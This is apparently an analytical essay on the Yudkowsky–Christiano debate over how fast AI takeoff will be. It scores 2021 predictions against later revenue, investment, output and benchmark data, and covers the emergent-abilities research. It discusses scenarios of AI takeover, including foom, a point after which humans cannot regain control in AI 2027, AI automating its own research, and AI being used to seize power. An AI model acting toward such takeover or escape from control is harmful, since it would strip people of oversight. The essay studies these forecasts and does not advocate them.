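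The critic on the other side conceded that Hanson had liked Cyc and had put too much weight on AI having many separate modules, and did not want to claim that he had performed well. The critic claimed only that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's idea that a small team with mid-2000s computers could find some deep insights and build an AI that took over the world. Nobody had built anything significant on LOGI in about fifteen years.

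The critic answered the point about influence with an analogy. Suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but not to anywhere near 50%. They moved towards the forecaster's view, but the forecaster was probably still overconfident. This seems to me the right way to score probabilities, though Yudkowsky still deserves credit for raising a question that others had ignored.

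A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, objected that its case depends on doubtful assumptions, either that superhuman AI will arrive in a world much like today's or that the changes by then won't matter. A commenter replied that both assumptions looked more plausible than they had in 2021. Investment in AI was growing very fast, but it was mostly speculation and spending on computers, without trillions in revenue behind it. AI was noticeably speeding up programming, but it wasn't clear that it was speeding up AI research much. Models were passing harder and harder tests before they had large effects on the economy. The commenter thought most people in 2021 would have been surprised to see widely available models reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad while the economy barely changed, and that Christiano and the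 reviewer should be more surprised than Yudkowsky and Soares.

This is the best of the verdicts for the discontinuity view, because it names a combination of events that one side had thought less likely than the other did. Christiano had expected AI to transform the economy at an earlier stage than Yudkowsky had. But Yudkowsky had agreed in advance that enormous spending on a single AGI project would count for Christiano, whether or not revenue had caught up. Revenue has also grown quickly since the commenter wrote, including Anthropic's, which Lifland mentioned to AXRP.

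A commenter in a separate discussion limited the verdict further by arguing that small economic effects are evidence against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, but weak evidence of how quickly AI's abilities are growing. Strong models with little economic effect could mean that progress is gradual and businesses are slow to use AI.

### Has takeoff started?

In the September 2025 discussion, one participant doubted that anyone could judge the old debate yet. None of the doublings in Christiano's test had happened, and AI had made no visible difference to world output. The participant remembered the debate as mostly about how fast progress would be once AI was much more advanced than anything that existed. On that reading, takeoff had not begun, and there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow.

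Another participant thought takeoff had begun, since AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The doubter answered that this would count against Christiano, who had expected AI that could produce 50% growth to come before AI that could produce 100%, probably by years. The world of 2025 was clearly nowhere near 50% growth. Anyone who thought takeoff was already under way, or who expected superintelligence within a couple of years, was therefore describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The doubter held neither view. A takeoff lasting a few years would still be far too slow for foom, so it would not simply prove Yudkowsky right.

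One commenter had long been annoyed by people who dismissed foom as science fiction and recommended Christiano's slow takeoff as the sensible alternative. The commenter thought they preferred Christiano's view because it sounded respectable. The commenter described that view as the industrial revolution, only a hundred times faster. If the industrial revolution took 150 years, the takeoff would take a year and a half, which the commenter thought was "pretty much what we are seeing". Someone replied that Christiano had expected it to take longer, perhaps five to ten years, and to go much further than the industrial revolution did.

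### What world output can reveal

The lack of a visible effect of AI on the economy may be weaker evidence than either side assumed. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* reports difficulty drawing a plausible curve on which AI shows up in world output well before it becomes superintelligent. A commenter answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, world output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output.

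The table works this backwards, with human output held constant at 1.

| Year | AI output at the start | AI output at the end | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 0.012 | 0.037 | 2.4% |
| Three years before | 0.037 | 0.11 | 7.1% |
| Two years before | 0.11 | 0.33 | 20% |
| One year before | 0.33 | 1 | 50% |
| The doubling year | 1 | 3 | 100% |

If AI output triples each year and human output stays flat, world output rises from 1.012 to 2 over the four years before the doubling year. That is a factor of 1.98, which narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If human output also grows by 3% a year, the factor is about 2.2 and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year, the factor is only about 1.5, or 1.7 with growing human output, and the takeoff counts as fast. Another commenter, using Nvidia's market value as a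 very loose stand-in for AI's contribution to wealth, also put the dividing line between tripling and quadrupling, but doubted their own arithmetic.

In this model AI adds only 2.4% to world output in the first of the four years, about as much as ordinary growth. A world four years away from explosive growth would therefore look much like the world of 2025, even if the takeoff later counted as slow. The model leaves out the gains from AI that makes people more productive without replacing them, and those could show up earlier. Still, the lack of faster growth is strong evidence against a slow takeoff only for someone who expects the doubling year very soon.

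After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, one post claimed that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. A commenter who had long predicted a fast takeoff said that the new models made one look more likely, because they made superintelligence look closer. The commenter expected world output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems don't have time to spread through the economy and double its output first.

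In the AI 2027 scenario, anyone waiting for economic output figures to decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky would get them too late to act on them. Lifland explained to AXRP that the scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial explosion in 2028 and 2029, when robots build factories that make more robots. By about the end of 2027, people in the scenario can no longer take back control. Another commenter suspected that a really fast takeoff would never appear in the statistics, because output would be obsolete as a measure before anyone had collected the data.

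### Christiano's own probability

In 2022 Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three, as he had in 2018. Scott Alexander reported this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* after talking to him.

An online commenter who is almost certainly Christiano gave similar numbers. The commenter was answering for Christiano's model and recalled choosing the four-year threshold. They put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and of the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20%. They first said the threshold was meant to mark growth more abrupt than any in history. A reply cited the research group AI Impacts, which had found two exceptions in one set of historical estimates, roughly during the agricultural revolution. In both, output had doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The commenter accepted the correction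 but doubted the estimates, which rest on guesses about ancient populations.

By spring 2026 Christiano thought a slow takeoff was "now only 40% likely", according to a commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier. The commenter did not give Christiano's reasons.

How much he changed his mind depends on how much of the remaining probability he had given to slow takeoff when he put the chance of a fast one at one-third. If takeoff must be either fast or slow, he had given slow a two-thirds chance. His odds on a slow takeoff then fell from 2 to 1 in favour to 3 to 2 against, a threefold change, equivalent to about 1.6 bits of evidence.

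But the earlier comment listed other outcomes, each at something like 10 to 20%. Two of them would be neither fast nor slow by the test. In one, explosive growth never happens, and in the other, a single dominant power halts growth before output ever doubles in four years. If those probabilities were separate from the 30% for a fast takeoff, they left only about 30 to 50% for a slow one, so 40% could be no change. The word "now" suggests that the commenter, at least, took the 40% as a fall. The safest reading is that Christiano became less confident, but nobody can work out by how much from the published figures.

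Christiano could give his test a lower chance of being met without having moved towards Yudkowsky's view, because he could expect abilities to improve as smoothly as before but powerful AI to arrive sooner. A new estimate for Yudkowsky's world, to which he gave 10 to 20%, would be a better comparison, but the 2026 report doesn't contain one.

### Whether anything before the end counts

Another argument for waiting is that the people who predicted sudden change expected it once AI could do AI research well enough to improve itself. The commenter who made this argument found smooth progress before that point mildly surprising but largely irrelevant to the debate. The commenter also offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, because AI was growing more capable much faster than it was producing economic value.

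Someone else replied that AI was already doing AI research. The commenter agreed that it was doing a tiny bit, but thought that AI-written code was a poor measure of this and that making synthetic training data was a narrow case. The other person could not imagine a magical threshold between AI doing 99.99% of the work and all of it, and guessed that AI was already doing closer to 20% of their own work than 1%. Here the two sides disagree about the mechanism of takeoff, so evidence from before full automation could matter. If research speeds up steadily as AI takes over more of it, there is less reason to expect a sudden change at the end.

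In 2023 a gradualist tried to calculate how strong the early evidence was. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they could be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when the sudden change comes. If the fast view's probability is spread evenly over the six powers of ten in that range, reaching $1 billion without a sudden change rules out a third of it, and the evidence favours the slow view by 3 to 2. Reaching $100 billion rules out two-thirds, and the evidence favours the slow view by 3 to 1, or about 1.6 bits.

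A revenue figure below the slow view's target could not favour the fast view in the same way. The gradualist compared this to Alice predicting that the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob predicting that it could end at any moment before then. Bob's theory becomes slightly less credible each day the world doesn't end, and this isn't unfair to Bob.

Someone who expected a fast takeoff rejected the calculation. They argued that a theory about what happens once AGI exists doesn't predict how much money earlier software will earn, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays, and nobody faults the law for that. They also didn't think language models were an early form of AGI at all. The gradualist answered that the comparison fails for any claim about takeoff speed, since expecting a fast takeoff means expecting that earlier systems won't transform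 the world first. The fast-takeoff proponent granted that there might be a ceiling on what earlier software could earn, but saw no reason to expect a low one. They said the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so it had always been obvious that software could earn more than $1 billion.

As the gradualist says, a fast takeoff implies some limit on what earlier AI achieves. But the objection still removes most of the early credit, because the calculation depends on where the fast view expects that limit to fall. A sensible proponent would have put very little probability on a limit below $1 billion, so the serious test comes nearer the trillions.

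The person who expected a fast takeoff also had a reason to think language models would level off. The models combine ideas from their training data very well, but in this person's view they can't invent new concepts, learn them permanently and keep building on them without going astray. A system that could do this might run in a loop and quickly become superhuman, perhaps within a couple of years of people learning how to build one.

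If that is right, almost nothing about language models is relevant to takeoff. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, a post about a sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI, doubted that a new method would change so much. The commenter thought it would still need time to pass through the range of human ability, and would probably first work on a huge cluster. The commenter expected someone with a much bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Much of Christiano's 2018 argument would then also apply to the new method, though his forecasts about language models would no longer support that argument.

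### Verdicts against both sides

The person in the September 2025 discussion who thought takeoff had begun also thought the debate had assumed a wrong picture of how AI would develop. People used to define takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but developers built systems with jagged abilities, strong at some tasks and weak at others. These systems aren't AGI, yet they can do things that most people would once have thought required it. Another commenter complained that old graphs of takeoff plot "intelligence" as a single quantity, which it no longer seems to be.

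The doubter replied that Christiano's argument had mostly been about AI's effect on society, which one can observe whether or not abilities are jagged. Christiano's test therefore still works, but jaggedness weakens his reason for expecting it to be met. He assumed that an AI slightly worse than a very powerful one would be almost as useful. An AI that can win a mathematics medal but can't run an office may have weaknesses that keep it from transforming the economy, and may then improve quickly once developers fix them. Jaggedness is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who expected a deep core of general intelligence to bring many abilities together. A commenter writing after o3 suggested that superintelligence might come from systems that were superhuman at coding and mathematics first and gained the missing abilities afterwards, a route that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky described in 2021.

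Another writer gave most of the credit to people outside the debate. The writer thought Yudkowsky deserved a great deal for expecting AGI within our lifetimes when most experts ridiculed the idea, but knew of only two people who had foreseen anything like the current pace, Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. A commenter added that in 2008 Legg's median date for AGI had been 2028. The writer, working from memory, had at first credited Jan Leike, another AI researcher, and corrected the name after the discussion. The writer also thought it would have been a mistake to put much trust in Moravec or Legg at the time, because dozens of equally confident forecasters had been wrong. These judgments are about when AI arrives, and someone could get the date right but still be wrong about takeoff.

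Larsen suggested in 2026, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, that people stop arguing about fast and slow takeoff. He called Christiano's threshold arbitrary and saw no reason to treat the worlds on either side of it as different in kind. He also thought the terms carry hidden assumptions, for example that a slow takeoff will alert the public or make AI easier to align with human intentions. He preferred to estimate the time between milestones, such as automating coding, all AI research and nearly the whole economy. Lifland's two-year median from automated coder to superintelligence is such an estimate.

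Someone replied that "fast" and "slow" were bad names for a sensible distinction. They said that whether progress is continuous or discontinuous had been one of the main disagreements in AI safety for about ten years, and that using dates instead would replace the arguments about causes with shallow forecasting. Larsen's milestones would be much easier to score, but the same two-year gap could contain steady improvement or a long wait followed by a jump.

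## Investment, revenue and output as a test

Christiano's threshold may be arbitrary, as Larsen complained, but it is numerical, and gradualists who claim to be ahead usually cite financial evidence. Doubling output in four years requires growth of 19% a year, more than three times the 5.5% of 2006–07, the fastest rate among the figures Christiano looked up during the 2021 dialogue.

If world output is $100 trillion a year, a round figure that came up in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, four ordinary years of 3% growth would raise it by about $13 trillion. Doubling it in four years would raise it by $100 trillion, so AI would have to account for roughly $87 trillion of yearly output by the end of the fourth year.

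### What AI earns and what it costs

In December 2024 Cotra forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would roughly triple to about $17 billion by December 2025. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. She reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had reached $30.5 billion. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, the opposite of the mistake people usually expect from forecasters.

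Part of her error may come from the starting figure. The survey she used put the three companies' combined annual run rate at $4.5 billion at the end of 2024, but a friend who looked into it thought $6.4 billion was closer. The lower figure can hardly be right, because Sherwood News reported in 2026, in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, that OpenAI alone had a run rate of $6 billion in 2024. With the friend's figure, the run rate grew a little less than fivefold in 2025, rather than almost sevenfold. A fast-growing company's run rate at the end of a year is also higher than its sales for that year. The three companies' sales in 2025 came to about $17 billion, little more than half their December run rate.

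The figures for 2026 are larger and less certain. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The same month The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At the end of September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Such a rise in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two outlets may have counted different things. These unaudited figures put the two companies' combined run rate somewhere between $105 billion and $135 billion. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026, which included xAI, was $110 billion.

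Spending is several times larger. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*, that the four firms planned to raise their capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion. These are plans, and they include data centres that also serve ordinary cloud customers, as well as spending unrelated to AI. Nvidia's sales figures are firmer, since it is a listed company reporting its own results. Fortune reported them in August, in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, and $89 billion of the quarter's sales came from data centres.

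Adoption is slower. McKinsey's survey of managers, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion reported expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites Census Bureau data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Counting users doesn't distinguish a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot from one that has reorganised around AI.

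The best productivity evidence comes from software, where one would expect the largest gains. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the whole, which can explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding would have been about 36% of the work of getting a product out. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of the range and a count of releases ignores their quality.

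| Yearly amount | Billions of dollars | Share of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue, December 2025 run rate | 30.5 | 0.03% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, mid-2026 run rates | 105 to 135 | 0.11 to 0.14% |
| Nvidia sales, latest quarter times four | 385 | 0.4% |
| Capital spending planned by four firms for 2026 | 725 | 0.7% |
| AI output at the end of a four-year doubling | 87,000 | 87% |

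World output is now somewhat above $100 trillion, so the true shares are a little smaller. The rows also overlap, because much of the capital spending goes to Nvidia. Revenue also differs from output, because AI companies pay for chips, power and rented computers out of their revenue, and national accounts count only the value they add. But customers may gain far more than they pay. Yudkowsky raised this in 2021, when he worried that competition would hold the income from Codex well below its value. Even if AI were worth ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, that would be only a little over 1% of world output.

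### The statements of 2021 against the figures

Christiano's best forecast was about investment. In the first conversation in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he described how things would get crazy before takeoff. Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip makers would expand so fast that they bid up the price of their inputs, and soaring valuations would pay for much of it. He expected yearly investment in the trillions, largely in hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would climb quickly mainly if AI could earn huge profits that no bureaucracy could block.

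Investors are spending before the profits arrive. The four firms plan to spend more than five times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. In July SiliconANGLE reported, in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, that Google's parent company alone would spend $195 billion to $205 billion. That is about four times the $50 billion at which Yudkowsky said an AGI project would start to look like Christiano's world, but he meant a single project and Alphabet's money is for many. Christiano had also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in one year, a far larger jump than the 77% rise.

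Christiano's forecast for Codex was far too low, allowing for less than $320 million a year after five doublings. If coding made up only a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, it would bring in more than $10 billion, over thirty times as much, and programmers are among both firms' most important customers. Christiano had called this slow climb the boring outcome and said Yudkowsky ought to be surprised each time it happened. The general rule behind the forecast, that income on a new scale does not come from nowhere, has held up better, since the industry has so far spent much more than it has earned.

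Yudkowsky gets little credit for the miss. He suggested that Christiano should win if income from Codex rose along a smooth exponential, and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure jumpiness. Revenue that grows severalfold each year for several years still follows an exponential, though a fast one.

Christiano also misjudged Nvidia, which he had expected to lose ground. He believed that it was selling its processors at ten times their cost and that Google had nearly caught up. The year before, he had favoured other chip companies' shares over Nvidia's, and his semiconductor holdings rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia's sales have doubled to $96 billion a quarter, so it can hardly have lost its customers to rivals, though sales figures don't show its markup or how its shares performed against other companies'. Christiano warned Yudkowsky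 that he could not claim afterwards to have been right without making a forecast of his own.

The researcher Carl Shulman joined in a few days later, and in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* he and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing about chips. Shulman expected spending on them to keep growing at enormous rates, with buyers getting more value than they paid for, although he too thought that other producers might topple Nvidia. Yudkowsky found the growth plausible, because people could use huge numbers of chips on the fringes of an economy that otherwise stayed "sad". The chip boom therefore doesn't show which of them was right. They disagreed about whether buyers would gain more than they spent, and McKinsey's flat 37% is weak evidence that most buyers don't yet.

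| Statement of 2021 | Position in autumn 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: investment reaches trillions, ahead of profit | Four firms plan $725 billion, far more than AI earns | Christiano |
| Yudkowsky: over $50 billion on one AGI project leans towards Christiano | Single firms spend more, but on many things | Christiano, weakly |
| Christiano: income from Codex doubles yearly from under $10 million | Income from coding tools is far higher | Neither |
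| Christiano: Nvidia loses ground | Nvidia's sales doubled in a year | Neither |
| Yudkowsky: world growth stays on trend until the end | No sign of a break | Yudkowsky, weakly |

The last row is weak evidence because Christiano had given no date for faster growth. Its absence by 2026 counts against him only to the extent that he thought it likely to come that early.

### A build-up, or a gap

A gradualist would read these figures as the start of what Christiano described. AI revenue is multiplying every year, investors are paying for capacity in advance, and a well-informed forecaster who expected benchmarks to outpace revenue in 2025 saw the opposite happen.

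But the rate of growth is awkward for his forecast, because a yearly tripling is almost on the border between slow and fast takeoff in the simple model that adds AI output to human output. Suppose AI output is now $135 billion, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic may be earning, and all other output stays at $100 trillion.

| AI output each year | Years until it matches the rest of the economy | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
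|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 9.5 | Slow |
| Triples | 6.0 | On the border |
| Quadruples | 4.8 | Fast |
| Multiplies by five | 4.1 | Fast |

Reported revenue has more than tripled in under ten months. If it kept growing at that pace until AI dominated the economy, the takeoff would count as fast. Anyone who cites this growth rate as proof of a slow takeoff has to explain why growth will slow.

The commenter who proposed this model is almost certainly Christiano, since the comment treats the four-year test as the writer's own. He conceded that AI's economic output was probably already growing more than threefold a year, but said several things ought to slow that growth or soften its effect. People and AI systems complement each other, producing more together than the sum of their separate outputs, so AI would start to lift growth earlier than the model allows. He gave a 30% chance that one source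 of complementarity, the limit on how long a task an AI can handle alone, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. New computers and factories also take time to build, and some of the recent growth comes from investment that cannot keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Firms may use most of their AI systems for AI research, where wages are rising very fast. If half of all AI labour went into research, progress would speed up once AI output equalled that of millions of people, long before it equalled that of billions. The economic return on additional AI systems, very small today, should also rise as the systems improve.

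Weighing all this, the commenter raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%. But almost all of that probability was now on takeoffs close to the border between fast and slow. Their estimate for anything like a sudden leap from an ordinary world had kept falling, to below 10%, which took them further from Yudkowsky's view.

The comment called the size of AI revenue before transformative AI probably the biggest question. According to the comment, a slow takeoff would be very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but at tens or hundreds of billions the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment. Revenue is still in the lower range. Christiano had also said in 2021 that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year if technology companies redirected money they already spent on research, so revenue of this size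 could appear without much extra output.

The rival reading is that AI's abilities have run ahead of its economic effects, as the discontinuity view implies. Christiano's own statements give it some support. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed their conversation, Yudkowsky asked him what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. Christiano mentioned big mismatches between what AI looked able to do and what it achieved, and AI that "looks really smart" without adding much value. Asked what should not happen before world output had doubled over a four-year period, he listed automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input, and giant projects in which Google automated Google with no big economic effect outside the company.

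AI companies are getting close to that list. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Cotra had judged around the turn of the year that technical progress would practically stop if an AI company dismissed its human researchers. So the condition about human input still holds, but by a smaller margin than one would expect while the world economy grows at its usual rate. Christiano did say that such things could happen at the beginning of the four-year doubling, but a gradualist who relies on this should expect growth to pick up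 very soon.

Yudkowsky attributed the gap to governments and institutions refusing to use what they have. His example was a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations. It is nearly worthless on existing roads but would be valuable in a new city built around it with fences and gates, and nobody builds that city. Shulman replied by going through American output by sector. He said manufacturing was worth trillions and could move to friendly places, finance was worth over a trillion, and software was worth close to half a trillion and almost entirely unregulated internally. He added that past growth already reflected a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI would be a very large technology even after allowing for the same amount. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning would not have led people in early 2020 to predict that some country would quickly build vaccine factories and sell the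 doses before American approval.

The evidence so far fits Shulman's account of where AI would find buyers, but neither man's account of what holds it back. Programmers don't need a regulator's approval to release most software, yet releases rose much less than coding did. Large companies have started using agents, but no more of them are seeing a profit from AI than before. The obstacle in both cases is the rest of the job, which AI doesn't yet do.

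### Why early arrival makes a slow takeoff less likely

Yudkowsky asked Christiano in 2021 whether his prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said the prediction would have been wrong, because something important it depended on had failed. Part of the reason is that each ordinary year leaves less time for a four-year doubling of output.

Growth need not be equal in all four years, and the four years may already have begun. If they start in October 2026, world output has to grow by an average of 19% a year to double by October 2030. If they started a year earlier, output grew by an ordinary 3% in the first year and has to average 25% growth over the remaining three. After two such years, the last two have to average 37%, and after three, output has to grow by 83% in the coming year. Anyone who expects world output to double within a single year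 before about 2030 therefore has to expect extraordinary growth to start almost at once.

Evidence that superhuman AI is near lowers the odds of a slow takeoff even for someone whose ideas about how AI develops haven't changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slow takeoff is 80% likely if superhuman AI comes late and 10% likely if it comes within a few years. If the forecaster gives early arrival a 20% chance, the overall chance of a slow takeoff is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66%. If the forecaster then sees new models and raises the chance of early arrival to 50%, the chance of a slow takeoff falls to 45%. These numbers are invented, but the drop is about as large as the one in Christiano's reported estimate.

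Ordinary growth today is evidence against superhuman AI arriving soon after a slow takeoff. Forecasters who are confident in gradual economic change will therefore conclude that superhuman AI is further off, while those who are confident that it's close will conclude that takeoff will be fast. One forecaster said that Christiano and Cotra had mostly moved toward later superhuman AI, while he had mostly moved toward a faster takeoff. He also remembered Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

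So much of the disagreement about economic evidence is about dates. When Christiano responded to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he thought the 2030s were the most likely decade for transformative AI, and that people found a slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly because they were picturing the 2020s.

### Is output the wrong thing to measure?

Some people on both sides of the argument about takeoff speed think world output, the measure Christiano chose, is a poor one. Yudkowsky argued that it adds up more small things than almost any other number. Products pass through many stages with a bottleneck at each, so he thought a leap in one component would hardly move the total until an AI could bypass the economy.

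The way statisticians calculate output adds to the problem. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys about twice as much. The thousandfold difference in technology has little effect on the result because the goods that AI can't make cheaper account for most of the price. Firms may also lose output at first, while they reorganise around a new technology.

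A more serious objection is that the decisive event may come before growth does. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and somebody has to build the factories and robots. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for that, but a political faction might still pay for it in order to take power. Proponents of this argument point out that European empires ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution raised world growth.

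That case is less clear because Britain, the leading country, was already growing unusually fast when little of that growth was visible in the world total. Its population, a fair stand-in for output in a farming economy, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, a rate with little precedent. If AI follows the same pattern, the early signs should appear in the national accounts of one or two countries, or in a single industry, before they show up in world output.

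These objections affect one possible result of Christiano's test more than the other. If world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, AI will have transformed the economy before the one-year doubling, and the discontinuity view will have been wrong. If it doesn't, the reason may be a sudden jump in ability, or steady progress that showed up late in the statistics. Christiano considered a version of this last case, in which AI takes over AI research before it has any physical effect on the economy, and thought it unlikely but coherent.

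As a substitute, he imagined alien accountants visiting Earth and valuing its companies by their future earnings. By the time AI took over its own improvement, he expected computing production and related research to be 10 to 20% of world output, and the accountants to value those companies at the equivalent of 80% or more. By that measure he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely. Real investors already make similar valuations. When Christiano answered the post about output, he put the value of all AGI efforts at perhaps the low hundreds of billions of dollars. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI alone was seeking funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*). But a valuation depends on the buyer's own forecast of takeoff, so it is poor evidence about which forecast is right.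 Yudkowsky drew a comparison with Tesla and Bitcoin, whose prices soared without much effect on housing or steel.

Computing is a better candidate, because the two men's expectations overlapped there. Yudkowsky cared little about output in general, since he guessed that doubling the world's hardware would bring AGI only about three months closer. Christiano guessed a year, and pointed out that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved in a little over a year, which makes a year of better software worth about one doubling of hardware. But Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth would feel like part of foom if it came from chip production quadrupling from 2.5% of world output. The four firms' capital spending is about 0.7% of world output. If it kept rising by 77% a year, it would pass 2.5% in 2029 and 10% in 2031. Whether it was on course would be clear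 from its suppliers' accounts long before then.

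## Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Revenue and investment depend on customers and investors as well as on what AI can do. Test scores measure AI's abilities more directly, and in 2022 they seemed to show that some abilities appear suddenly.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers measure its errors as loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power and parameters, the numbers that a network learns. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which models did no better than guessing across a wide range of sizes, until at some size the score rose sharply. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it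 by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

One prominent example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero as training compute (the number of operations used in training) grew by several powers of ten, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. According to Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, scores on multi-digit addition were flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, a 130-fold range. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before their arithmetic scores rose.

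The table gives the size at which some of these abilities first showed up.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 |
| Mathematical word problems, with written-out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 13 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31 |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 31 |
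| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 50 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 250 |

Both sides of the takeoff debate could cite results on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at its largest size, and its makers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. The ability appeared suddenly, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it came from more scale, which Christiano thought would be enough.

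Emergence is a problem for Christiano's assumption that a slightly weaker AI would be almost as useful. If an AI trained with half the compute can't do the job at all, nobody can sell it, and the earlier transformation he expected doesn't happen.

But the charts plot scores against model size, and takeoff is about time. Going from three-digit to five-digit addition took GPT-3 about 13 times as much compute. When compute doubled every six months, as it did until 2020, an increase that large took nearly two years. A jump between neighbouring points on the chart can therefore be consistent with a gradual takeoff, though it would feel sudden to a company that trained both models at once. The size at which an ability appears also differs between models. On 14 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues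 thought better training data might be one reason.

People who cite emergence can mean a jump in a model's score, its ability, or its effects. The 2022 charts show jumps in scores. A jump in ability would mean that the way the model solves the task also changed abruptly, and a jump in effects would mean that something outside the laboratory changed quickly as a result. Each can happen without the others. For example, when GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers, this had no noticeable effect on the economy, because calculators could already do it.

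### How a steady gain can look like a leap

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

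| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens out of ten | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
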